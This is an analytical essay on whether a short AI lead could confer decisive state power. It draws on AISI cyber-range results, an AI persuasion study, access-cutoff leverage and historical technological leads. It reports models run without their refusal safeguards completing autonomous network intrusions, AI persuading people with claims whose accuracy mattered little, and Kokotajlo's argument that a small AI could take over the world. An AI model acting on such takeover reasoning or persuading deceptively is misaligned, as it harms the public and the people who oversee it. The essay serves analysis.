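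The danger of war is greater when one side expects to become weaker. States that feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage have sometimes fought a preventive war, meaning one fought now to avoid a worse position later. They might do so over AI even if the fear was unfounded. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. But countermeasures won't prevent a war if leaders don't believe they would work.

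Let *q* be the probability that a government assigns to its rival gaining decisive power, *H* the harm it expects from that, *K* the cost of attacking, and *s* the chance that the attack prevents it. Attacking looks better than waiting when

***q* > *K* ÷ (*sH*)**

If *H* is 100, a cyberattack with a *K* of 5 and a 30% chance of working looks worthwhile once the government thinks the leader is more than 17% likely to gain decisive power. Missile strikes with a *K* of 60 and a 70% chance of working look worthwhile only above 86%. If the strikes would start a nuclear war, raising *K* to 100, they would not be worthwhile even if the government were certain the leader would gain decisive power. Governments are therefore much more likely to try a cyberattack first. But the leader may respond to the cyberattack with something worse, so the government's estimate of *K* could be far too low.

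States may show restraint for two reasons. Rendall and colleagues think many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them less likely to fight over it. Weisiger thinks preventive war should be unlikely if leaders understand how hard it would be to win quickly even with AGI. Both reasons depend on *q* staying low, and it could rise quickly if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself week by week. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war over weapons that did not threaten to end its independence.

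Aschenbrenner's plan for an American lead requires China to stay within these limits. He wants the United States to get far enough ahead that it can slow down for safety and negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues point out that this assumes China will not attack first. MAIM has a related problem. The threat of sabotage restrains a leader only if its rivals seem frightened enough of its AI to attack, but rivals that frightened may also attack a project that was never meant to achieve dominance.

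## Cyberattack, intelligence and persuasion, which need little construction

Most of the delays that use up a short lead come from construction, which also lets rivals see what the leader is doing. Hacking, intelligence analysis and persuasion avoid most of that delay and exposure because they run on computers and networks that already exist. A leader could start using a better model for them within days or weeks, without being held up by shortages of gears, turbines or interceptors. Anyone who argues from physical limits that a lead of a few months can't be decisive has to address these three separately.

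### What AI can do to a computer network

AISI measures hacking ability on simulated networks called cyber ranges, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. The table gives its main results for 2026.

| Range | What the model attacks | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weakly defended company network; 32 steps, about 20 hours for a human expert | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
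| | | Newer version of Mythos Preview, May | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system; 7 steps | Newer version of Mythos Preview, May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company network with no planted route in | GPT-6.2 Astra, December | 12 of 12 |

No model had completed The Last Ones before April, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that before that month's jump, the length of hacking tasks that models could reliably do had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a seven-month lead lets the leader's AI do tasks nearly three times as long as those its rival's AI can do.

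In hacking, a short lead can be the difference between never succeeding and always succeeding. AISI spent five months building a cybersecurity test called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try. A typical run took 15 hours and cost $168. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the slightly older GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, but GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, failed every time. Only a few months separate GPT-5.6 Sol from GPT-6 Astra.

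Zero Energy was still easier to attack than many real networks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the range had automatic security software but no people or AI responding to the attack. One standard Windows protection was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI also tested the models without the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work, although a government using its own country's best model could presumably do the same. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because the models did original security research that AISI had never seen before.

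OpenAI had already given GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for hacking ability, "Critical", on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model meets this threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target without human help when given only a general goal. In OpenAI's tests, Astra broke into a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

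The security company Irregular, which tested the model with OpenAI, was more cautious. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But neither model solved any in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target. The two companies may define a hardened target differently. Astra was also no better than its predecessor at evasion. It succeeded about half the time, which matters a great deal if an attacker has to stay hidden for months.

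### From breaking in to disabling a country

Weisiger considers hacking the area where AGI is most likely to outperform people by a wide margin, but he points out that no cyberattack has ever disabled a whole society. Russia has some of the world's most capable hackers and has had strong reason to try in Ukraine. Its experience shows how hard this is for people, but it is weaker evidence about AI that can attack thousands of networks at once for a few hundred dollars each.

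Weisiger also argues that AGI would have no reliable way into systems that are physically cut off from other networks. Stuxnet shows that such systems are not perfectly safe, but attacking each one may require its own plan, and perhaps a human agent to carry something inside. A country can't isolate everything, because banks, hospitals and food suppliers need connections to work. In November 2026, some British meat suppliers found that their fridges had warmed up overnight after hackers attacked software that supermarkets use across Europe.

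The same month, a cyberattack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people. The department itself took many services offline as a precaution, and payments continued as normal (Pylas, 2026, *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*). The online system for its main working-age benefit was back after six days, while other services were still down (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack*). The prime minister said AI appeared to have enabled the attack, though IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that this was not a completed forensic finding.

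Repair limits how much damage an attacker can keep up. If attacks continue at a steady rate, then

**organisations offline = successful attacks per day × average days to repair**

If each repair takes six days, an attacker would need almost 1,700 successful attacks a day to keep 10,000 organisations offline. At $168 each, these would cost about $280,000 a day. The attacker would have more trouble finding new ways in as defenders closed the old ones than paying for the attacks. If defenders blocked half the attacks and halved the repair time, the same number of attacks would keep only 2,500 organisations offline.

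The defender's position looks much worse if hackers can break machinery, because a country can restore software from backups but might wait years for new transformers or turbines. Cooling Tower is the most relevant test because it simulates an attack on industrial equipment. A model has now completed it, but the test, like The Last Ones, had no active defenders.

An attacker could also try to get into many networks in advance and strike them all on one day. Suppose it hides in 1,000 networks and has only a 1% chance of being found in each. It should then expect about ten discoveries, and the chance that nobody finds anything is

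0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ **0.004%**

Discovering one intrusion might not reveal the rest of the plan, but it would show the defender what method to look for elsewhere. But a cyberattack can be useful even if it only partly succeeds. A disarming nuclear strike can fail because it missed one submarine, while a hacker who shuts down 700 of 1,000 networks has still done enormous harm.

Defenders can use AI too. In a two-week trial, AISI had several leading models search a test copy of its research platform, and they found a flaw that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview dangerous enough to start an initiative costing more than $100 million to secure critical software, as Epoch AI notes. OpenAI soon released GPT-5.5, which performed about as well on a range of hacking tests, and no catastrophe followed. That is mildly reassuring, but the public version of GPT-5.5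 had safeguards, and no state was using it to fight a war.

Finding flaws is often faster than fixing them, because someone has to install each fix on every affected machine. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to deal with flaws "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A leader in AI would also have to choose between fixing a flaw and exploiting it, because much of its economy runs on the same software as its rival's. If it has its companies fix the flaw, the rival may learn of the fix and install it too, but if it keeps the flaw secret for an attack, its own banks and power companies stay exposed.

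Using hacking to coerce a government is harder than using it to cause damage. A state can threaten to bomb a power station without revealing how to stop the bomber, but if it threatens a cyberattack and reveals the software flaw it plans to use, the rival can fix that flaw. It could black out one city as a demonstration, but engineers everywhere else would then start looking for the cause. The threat would stay credible only if the leading state's AI kept finding new flaws faster than the rival could fix them, which is plausible for a while if the rival's AI is much worse.

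### Intelligence gains that a rival can't see

Governments already collect more data than their analysts can study, so better AI could improve their intelligence without any new satellites or sensors. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that rivals might never notice a leader in AI getting more out of recordings and photographs it already had. If the leader instead filled the ocean with sensors or built a huge missile defence, rivals could see it happening and would have time to respond.

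The computing would also be easy to hide. At the earlier estimate of 15 AI workers per H100-equivalent, a million AI analysts would need only about 6% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

An advantage can last much longer if the rival doesn't notice it. In a hypothetical case, a leader needs one month to put a new method of analysis to use, and its rival needs six months to change its codes and habits. If the rival notices the method as soon as it is in use, the advantage lasts six months. If the rival understands the danger only when it gets the same AI at month 7, it isn't safe until month 13, so the advantage lasts twelve months.

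A rival can still take general precautions, such as keeping its missile launchers on the move, without knowing about any particular method. But these precautions cost money and make operations clumsier, so a government is less likely to keep them up for years against a threat it can't see.

Better analysis also can't reveal what no sensor recorded. Winter-Levy expects testing and institutional habits to slow the use of a breakthrough, even if the technology changes overnight.

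Like a secret software flaw, this kind of knowledge is more useful for surprise than for threats, because revealing it helps the rival protect itself. The leader could still gain a lot in negotiations without making threats, because a government that knows the lowest offer its opponent will accept can make that offer.

### Winning arguments

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares leading AI models with several groups of human persuaders. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, and rated their agreement again. The table shows how far each human group moved opinion, compared with a chat about an unrelated subject, and how much further the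 AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement | AI's extra shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

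The debaters had helped choose the topics, prepared for hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Their slight improvement was not statistically significant.

AI seems to have won mostly by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words in 95 seconds. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims predicted how persuasive a conversation was, and their accuracy made little difference.

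In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a company that had long raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they detected no effect on a new decision to donate.

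A foreign power could still try to use AI persuasion to change an election. Suppose it gets a tenth of all voters into conversations like these, and each point of agreement adds a point of vote share among them, which is a generous assumption. Conversations just before the vote would move the result by about 1.3 points, enough to decide a close election. Conversations half a year earlier would move it by about 0.2 points. In a country with 50 million voters, the foreign power would need five million people to talk to its AI for about a quarter of an hour each, which the study's participants were paid to do. Repeated conversations might have a more lasting effect, but the study didn't test this.

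Changing a government's policy directly is different from persuading the participants, who were deciding about a pound or about policies they had no power over. A head of government has advisers, has interests and a career at stake, and expects foreign powers to attempt manipulation. Weisiger doubts that any perfectly worded message could make policymakers, soldiers or citizens act against their core interests. He adds that people who suspect a message is AI propaganda may resist more strongly. Officials might be easier to influence through an AI assistant they use and trust every day, because they would not see its advice as foreign propaganda.

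### Selling or withholding the best AI

Whoever supplies that assistant has some power over its users. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI developers could tilt public debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to the models. A leader could also threaten to cut off access.

A threat to cut off a customer's access to the best model is only as strong as that model's advantage over the next best one the customer can get. On AISI's expert-level hacking tasks in spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, scored 52.4%. A customer that lost Mythos Preview could have switched to GPT-5.5 without getting a lower score on this test. A company acting alone therefore has little leverage while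 it has a near-equal competitor.

A government that controlled both companies would have more leverage. Customers it cut off would have to fall back on open-weight models, which AISI has found to be only months behind on hacking and which nobody can withdraw once people have downloaded them. A six-month-old model is probably good enough for ordinary office work, and a country would be unlikely to change its foreign policy to avoid using one.

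Security is the most likely exception. If the newest model can break into networks that the previous one could not, a country with only the older model may be unable to find its own weaknesses before an attacker does. To prevent misuse, OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to more defenders later. A government could restrict access in the same way to reward friendly countries, and those that feared an AI-enabled attack might make large concessions to get it.

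As with rare earths, each cut-off also gives customers a reason to find another supplier, and the leader loses the revenue. A sudden cut-off could still hurt customers badly in the first weeks, before they moved their work to another model.

### Coercing states with and without nuclear weapons

Winter-Levy accepts that new forms of power might bypass nuclear weapons. But he told 80,000 Hours that the record of using sanctions, information campaigns and cyberattacks to coerce nuclear-armed states is "extremely mixed, to put it very generously". He explains this with a standard idea from nuclear strategy, that once both sides have nuclear weapons, the outcome of a dispute depends less on which side is stronger than on which cares more and will run the greater risk of nuclear war. A state that faces the loss of its territory or the fall of its government usually cares more than the state threatening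 it.

This is a convincing reason why hacking alone would not give a leader in AI control over China or Russia. If a cyberattack brought a nuclear power close to collapse, its government could threaten to use its nuclear weapons, unless the attack had also disabled nuclear command and control. The argument is much weaker for small demands. No government could credibly threaten nuclear war over a fishing dispute or an export licence, so a leader in AI might win many such disputes by causing limited damage each time.

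Most countries have no nuclear weapons and have this protection only if a nuclear-armed ally provides it. But even against unprotected countries, military superiority often fails to bring obedience, as in Iraq and Afghanistan. Winter-Levy also cites the American defeat in Vietnam, and Weisiger thinks that even a state with a nuclear monopoly might struggle to get its way in everyday disputes.

These cases are good evidence that AI would not make it easy to govern a hostile population, but they are a poor guide to what a rich, peaceful country would do if a foreign power could repeatedly shut down its banks and hospitals. The Taliban had few computer networks to lose and were fighting over who would rule their country. A government with a modern economy has far more to lose, and much less reason to refuse if the country leading in AI asks it only to close a port to a rival or to buy the leading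 country's AI.

A short lead in AI therefore seems easiest to turn into political power over smaller states without nuclear weapons. But a rival only a few months behind the leader could offer those states its own AI and help with repairs, and would have strong reasons to do so.

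## What past technological leads achieved

States have held much larger technological leads than today's AI lead of four to nine months. The table compares six of them, which are not a random sample. People cite the Gulf War and the Spanish conquests because the stronger side won easily, and most of the others because it didn't.

| Stronger and weaker side | Lead | How long it lasted | How the weaker side could hit back | What the stronger side got |
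|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain against the Aztecs and Incas, from 1519 | Steel, horses, guns and ships | Decades | Local revolts, but no way to reach Spain | Both empires |
| United States against the Soviet Union, 1945–1949 | The only nuclear weapons | Four years | A huge army close to Western Europe | Few clear concessions |
| United States against North Vietnam, 1964–1975 | Far more firepower, and nuclear weapons | The whole war | Guerrilla war, with Soviet and Chinese supplies | A ceasefire, then its ally's defeat |
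| United States against North Korea, since 1968 | An economy now about 1,000 times as large | Decades | Artillery near Seoul, and later nuclear weapons | No disarmament |
| Coalition against Iraq, 1991 | 20–30 years in weapons, by Aschenbrenner's estimate | The whole war | Missiles and chemical weapons | Kuwait, but no new government in Iraq |
| United States against the Taliban, 2001–2021 | Aircraft, sensors and precision weapons | The whole war | Guerrilla war | Kabul for almost 20 years |

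### The Gulf War

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War to show what a lead of a few decades in weapons can do. He puts the dead at 292 for the American-led coalition and 20,000 to 50,000 for Iraq. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks.

In *Victory Misunderstood*, Stephen Biddle (1996) argues that technology alone can't explain the coalition's low losses in the 1991 Gulf War. US Marines fought mostly in 1960s tanks, without the thermal sights that let newer tanks see through darkness and dust, yet they lost fewer tanks than the US Army did. In American training exercises, units with the newest tanks almost always lost to a highly skilled team simulating an enemy with T-72s, Iraq's best tanks. Bombing hadn't removed the opposition either. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the air campaign, and Biddle estimates that at least 600 of them fought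 back.

He thinks the coalition won so easily because its technology let skilled troops exploit Iraqi mistakes. Iraq's elite Republican Guard piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles couldn't stop a modern shell, and in the flat desert they showed the attackers where to aim. Iraqi lookouts also failed to warn the main force that American tanks were coming.

Biddle tested this explanation with computer simulations of the Battle of 73 Easting, in which a small American force destroyed an Iraqi brigade. He changed the technology or the mistakes and counted how many of the 68 American vehicles were lost.

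| American technology | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Heat-sensing sights and control of the air | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
| The same | No warning | 5 |
| The same | Poor positions | About 2 |
| The same | Neither | Almost 50 |
| Control of the air only | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| Neither | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |

When the Americans had all their technology but Iraq corrected both mistakes, American losses rose from 2 vehicles to almost 50 and Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30. In another run, Iraq made both mistakes, but the American vehicles arrived strung out, as a poorly trained unit's might, and the Americans lost more than 25.

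These results suggest that a 20-year lead in weapons is not enough by itself. But such a lead leaves the weaker side little room for error, since correcting only one of the two mistakes barely helped against the full technology. Biddle concludes that better weapons widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but don't greatly change wars between equally skilled ones.

It is unclear which side of the AI debate this supports. Biddle treats technology and skill as separate causes, but better AI might improve both, by designing weapons as well as by planning attacks and spotting an enemy's mistakes. An AI several months behind could still advise a rival's army to dig in and post lookouts. The simulations also provide only weak support for a general rule, since they cover one desert battle and only two of the Iraqi army's many mistakes.

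The coalition regained Kuwait only by fighting, because Iraq had ignored an ultimatum to leave. Iraq may not have known that it faced one of the most one-sided defeats in modern history. According to Biddle, every published forecast of coalition losses was at least three times too high, and most were more than ten times too high. If the coalition's own experts couldn't tell how large its advantage was, the coalition could hardly expect that advantage to make Iraq give in.

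### The Spanish conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later he had conquered the Aztec capital. Hendrycks and colleagues use this conquest to suggest how overwhelming sole possession of superintelligence might be.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argues instead that an advantage doesn't have to be overwhelming to bring control over millions of people. He is writing about a small AI system taking over the world, but the argument could apply to a state too. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. He thinks the Spaniards also had better strategy and diplomacy, probably because they had learned from earlier conquests.

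The Spaniards' diplomacy mattered because most of the soldiers on their side were local allies. In the final attack on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too.

Matthew Barnett and other readers objected that Kokotajlo had given too little weight to disease. Smallpox killed enormous numbers of people who had no immunity to it. In Peru, it had killed the Inca emperor and helped start a civil war before Francisco Pizarro arrived in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Kokotajlo replied that an empire that had lost 90% of its strength would still have been far stronger on paper than the Spaniards. But an empire that loses 90% of its people may lose much more than 90% of its strength, because there may be nobody left to command armies or bring in the harvest.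 Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests might require "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three long history books.

His best evidence against the disease explanation is Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513. Disease played no part in Afonso's success, and some of his enemies had more cannons. But Afonso wanted only ports, so he is a better example of a small force winning battles than of one dominating empires.

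Of the six cases, the conquests of Mexico and Peru come closest to a decisive strategic advantage, at least within one region. The Aztecs and Incas couldn't attack Spain, and they had too little experience of Europeans to guess what Cortés and Pizarro intended. Pizarro got close to the Inca emperor by claiming to come in peace, then took him hostage. The United States and China have watched each other closely for decades, so neither is likely to make that mistake.

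A state that was only moderately ahead in AI could still copy the Spaniards' use of allies by offering weapons and intelligence to its rival's resentful neighbours and letting them do much of the fighting. Even with allies, conquest could take a long time. The Incas learned to fight back, and one rebellion destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements. Spain did not fully control the region until 1572, 40 years after Pizarro arrived.

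### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it had very few for most of that time. It had about 2 at the end of 1945, 13 in mid-1947, 50 in mid-1948 and 170 in 1949. In 1948 it kept its bombs unassembled, and a team of about 39 people needed two days to put one together. Only around 30 of its bombers could carry them.

The American atomic monopoly therefore became most useful just as it was ending. In May 1949 the Harmon Report, an American military study, estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill about 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%. It concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet Union had recently won a war in which it lost about ten times as many people. Its army could also have responded by invading Western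 Europe.

During these four years, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and communists took power in Czechoslovakia with Soviet support. In June 1948, Soviet forces cut off the roads and railways into West Berlin. The United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but none of them could carry atomic bombs. The United States supplied the city by air for almost a year until the Soviet Union ended the blockade. The monopoly may have discouraged the Soviet Union from directly attacking the airlift or Western Europe, though nobody can be sure it would otherwise have attacked.

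President Truman also chose not to make full use of the American nuclear monopoly. He kept the bombs under civilian control even during the Berlin crisis, and he rejected calls for a preventive war to stop the Soviet Union from getting its own bomb. A more ruthless president might have gained more from the same weapons. But with so few bombs, a preventive war would probably have been long and would have put Western Europe at risk.

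In August 1949, the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb, a close copy of an American design that spies had given it. The CIA had thought mid-1953 the most likely date, so it had overestimated the American lead by about four years. If the CIA had been right, the United States would have had more than 1,000 nuclear weapons by the time the Soviet Union tested its first.

### Vietnam, Afghanistan and North Korea

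The side with better weapons lost the Vietnam War despite suffering far fewer military deaths. North Vietnam and its allies in the South lost about 1.1 million fighters, by the Vietnamese government's later count, while the United States lost about 58,000 soldiers and the South Vietnamese army perhaps 250,000. South Vietnam's government collapsed in 1975, two years after American troops had left.

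The United States limited its own options in Vietnam. It never used nuclear weapons there, and it never invaded North Vietnam, partly because it feared China would enter the war, as China had in Korea. North Vietnam was also fighting over who would govern the country, which mattered far more to it than the outcome did to most Americans.

Afghanistan shows that winning a war can be very different from governing the country afterwards. In 2001 the United States toppled the Taliban government in about two months, using air power, small teams of soldiers and, like Cortés, local allies. It then spent almost 20 years supporting a new government, which collapsed in August 2021 as American forces left.

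As Weisiger points out, the United States didn't fail in Vietnam and Afghanistan for lack of military power, but it may have lacked other kinds of capacity. It had too few people who spoke the local languages, and its soldiers often couldn't tell insurgents from civilians. American voters also grew tired of the wars. A leader with AI translators, constant surveillance and robot police might have much less trouble with all of these, though outsiders ruling this way could provoke even stronger resistance. The two wars are therefore better evidence about superior weapons than about a fully automated occupation.

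North Korea resisted the United States for decades before its first nuclear test in 2006, although it is often cited as proof that nuclear weapons protect a poor country from a rich one. In 1968 it seized an American intelligence ship, the USS *Pueblo*, which it still has, and held the crew for 11 months despite American threats. It released them after the United States signed an apology that it had already publicly disowned.

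Long before its first nuclear test in 2006, North Korea had artillery within range of Seoul and an alliance with China. A country may therefore be able to deter an attack with much less than a nuclear arsenal, at least if it can hit something the stronger side values. North Korea's nuclear weapons have since made attacking it even more dangerous. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a weaker state can adopt a nuclear policy that makes even a limited conventional attack likely to escalate, so successful conventional coercion should be rare. A country leading in AI could reduce the danger to Seoul if it had excellent missile defences and enough drones to destroy the artillery, but China might still intervene.

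### Statistical evidence on nuclear threats

Case studies can be chosen to support almost any conclusion, so political scientists have also looked for patterns across many disputes. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Standoffs*, studied 210 threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one or more states demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. Some threats came from several states at once, so the data contain 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of these pairs.

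They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand without the challenger using force. The table gives the success rates.

| Challenger | Threats that succeeded | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Has nuclear weapons | 20% | 32% for challengers without them |
| Has nuclear weapons and the target doesn't | 16% | 33% for all other pairs |

Sechser and Fuhrmann then used a statistical model to allow for other differences, including conventional strength, past conflicts and what was at stake. In the model, having nuclear weapons lowered the predicted chance of success from 41% to 29%, but the difference was too uncertain to show that nuclear weapons reduce the chance of success. The conclusion was the same when they counted warheads or used looser definitions of success.

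With only 49 nuclear pairs, a few cases make a big difference. Ten of these threats succeeded. Five more successes would have raised the rate to 31%, almost the same as for states without nuclear weapons, but reaching 50% would have taken about 15 more successes instead of five. If the threats are comparable, the data are therefore weak evidence that nuclear weapons make threats less effective but fairly good evidence against a large benefit.

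Nuclear states might make harder demands than other states, which would hide any advantage they had. Sechser and Fuhrmann checked for this and found that nuclear states made hard demands less often. 51% of their demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72% of other states' demands.

In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), Matthew Kroenig reached a conflicting result. He studied 52 pairs of nuclear-armed states in crises and found that the state with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win. In a later book chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, he estimated that these states were over ten times more likely to achieve their basic goals. He argues that a state with more weapons expects to lose less in a nuclear war, so it can run a greater risk of one and wait for its opponent to back down.

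The studies disagree partly because they count different things. Kroenig used a database of international crises, but Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85% of those crises contain no coercive threat. For instance, the database lists a 1964 hostage rescue in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the United States made no threat against the Soviet Union. It also doesn't separate concessions won by threats from victories won by fighting.

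Kroenig (2013) argued in an online debate that something was wrong with Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, because some of their results implied that militarily weaker states were better at coercion. One reader suggested that weak states might make threats only when they expect to succeed. Kroenig replied that Sechser and Fuhrmann's own tests had ruled this out.

The 52 pairs in Kroenig's sample come from only 20 crises, according to South Asian Voices, so they are far from 52 independent tests. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev reanalysed his data in *Survivability Not Superiority* and found that having weapons able to survive an attack mattered more than having the larger arsenal. They warn against strong conclusions because the sample is small and the results depend on the choice of statistical model. If their finding is right, a leader in AI would gain little from building more nuclear weapons while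 its rival's submarines stayed hidden, but could gain a lot by finding those submarines.

Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that both sides have neglected how states get into crises. A government that knows it is weaker and cares less will usually give way early or avoid the dispute. The remaining crises are between well-matched states, so the nuclear balance won't predict who wins them. The balance should matter more when a threat takes the target by surprise, because the target had no chance to stay out of the dispute. Their examples include the American threat to Japan in 1945.

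Two points support the case for an AI lead. Data on threats could understate the value of being ahead, because they leave out concessions that a weaker state makes before anyone threatens it. A breakthrough in AI could also surprise a rival in the middle of a dispute that it had entered expecting to be evenly matched.

Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation for their result also fits AI less well than it fits nuclear weapons. They argue that nuclear threats fail because nuclear weapons can't seize territory or rescue hostages without destroying them, and because a nuclear strike would do the challenger too much political harm. Drones and cyberattacks are more precise, so a country leading in AI could more credibly threaten to use them in a minor dispute.

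### What carries over to AI

None of these technologies, from Spanish guns to the atomic bomb, could help design a better version of itself. The Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly by copying a four-year-old bomb design. Copying an old AI model would help a rival much less if the leader's AI were doing most of the research on better models.

Automating research with AI would have made the American nuclear monopoly more valuable only if it had sped up American work much more than Soviet work. If AI had made weapons research and production ten times faster in the United States, the country could have gone from 2 bombs to 170 in about five months. But if Soviet work had also become ten times faster, the Soviet Union would have tested its own bomb in about five months too.

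Two limits on past technological leads probably apply to AI too. A state needs enough weapons, not just the design for them, and a weaker side can inflict heavy losses on the winner with nuclear weapons, artillery or a long guerrilla war. An AI lead would have to overcome both limits, although it might help a state build weapons faster and defend itself better than any earlier lead did.

Past restraint is a much less reliable guide to how a country leading in AI would act. The United States could have used nuclear weapons in Vietnam or attacked the Soviet Union before 1949. It did neither, partly for moral and political reasons. A government with fewer scruples, or one convinced that its lead was about to disappear, might decide differently.
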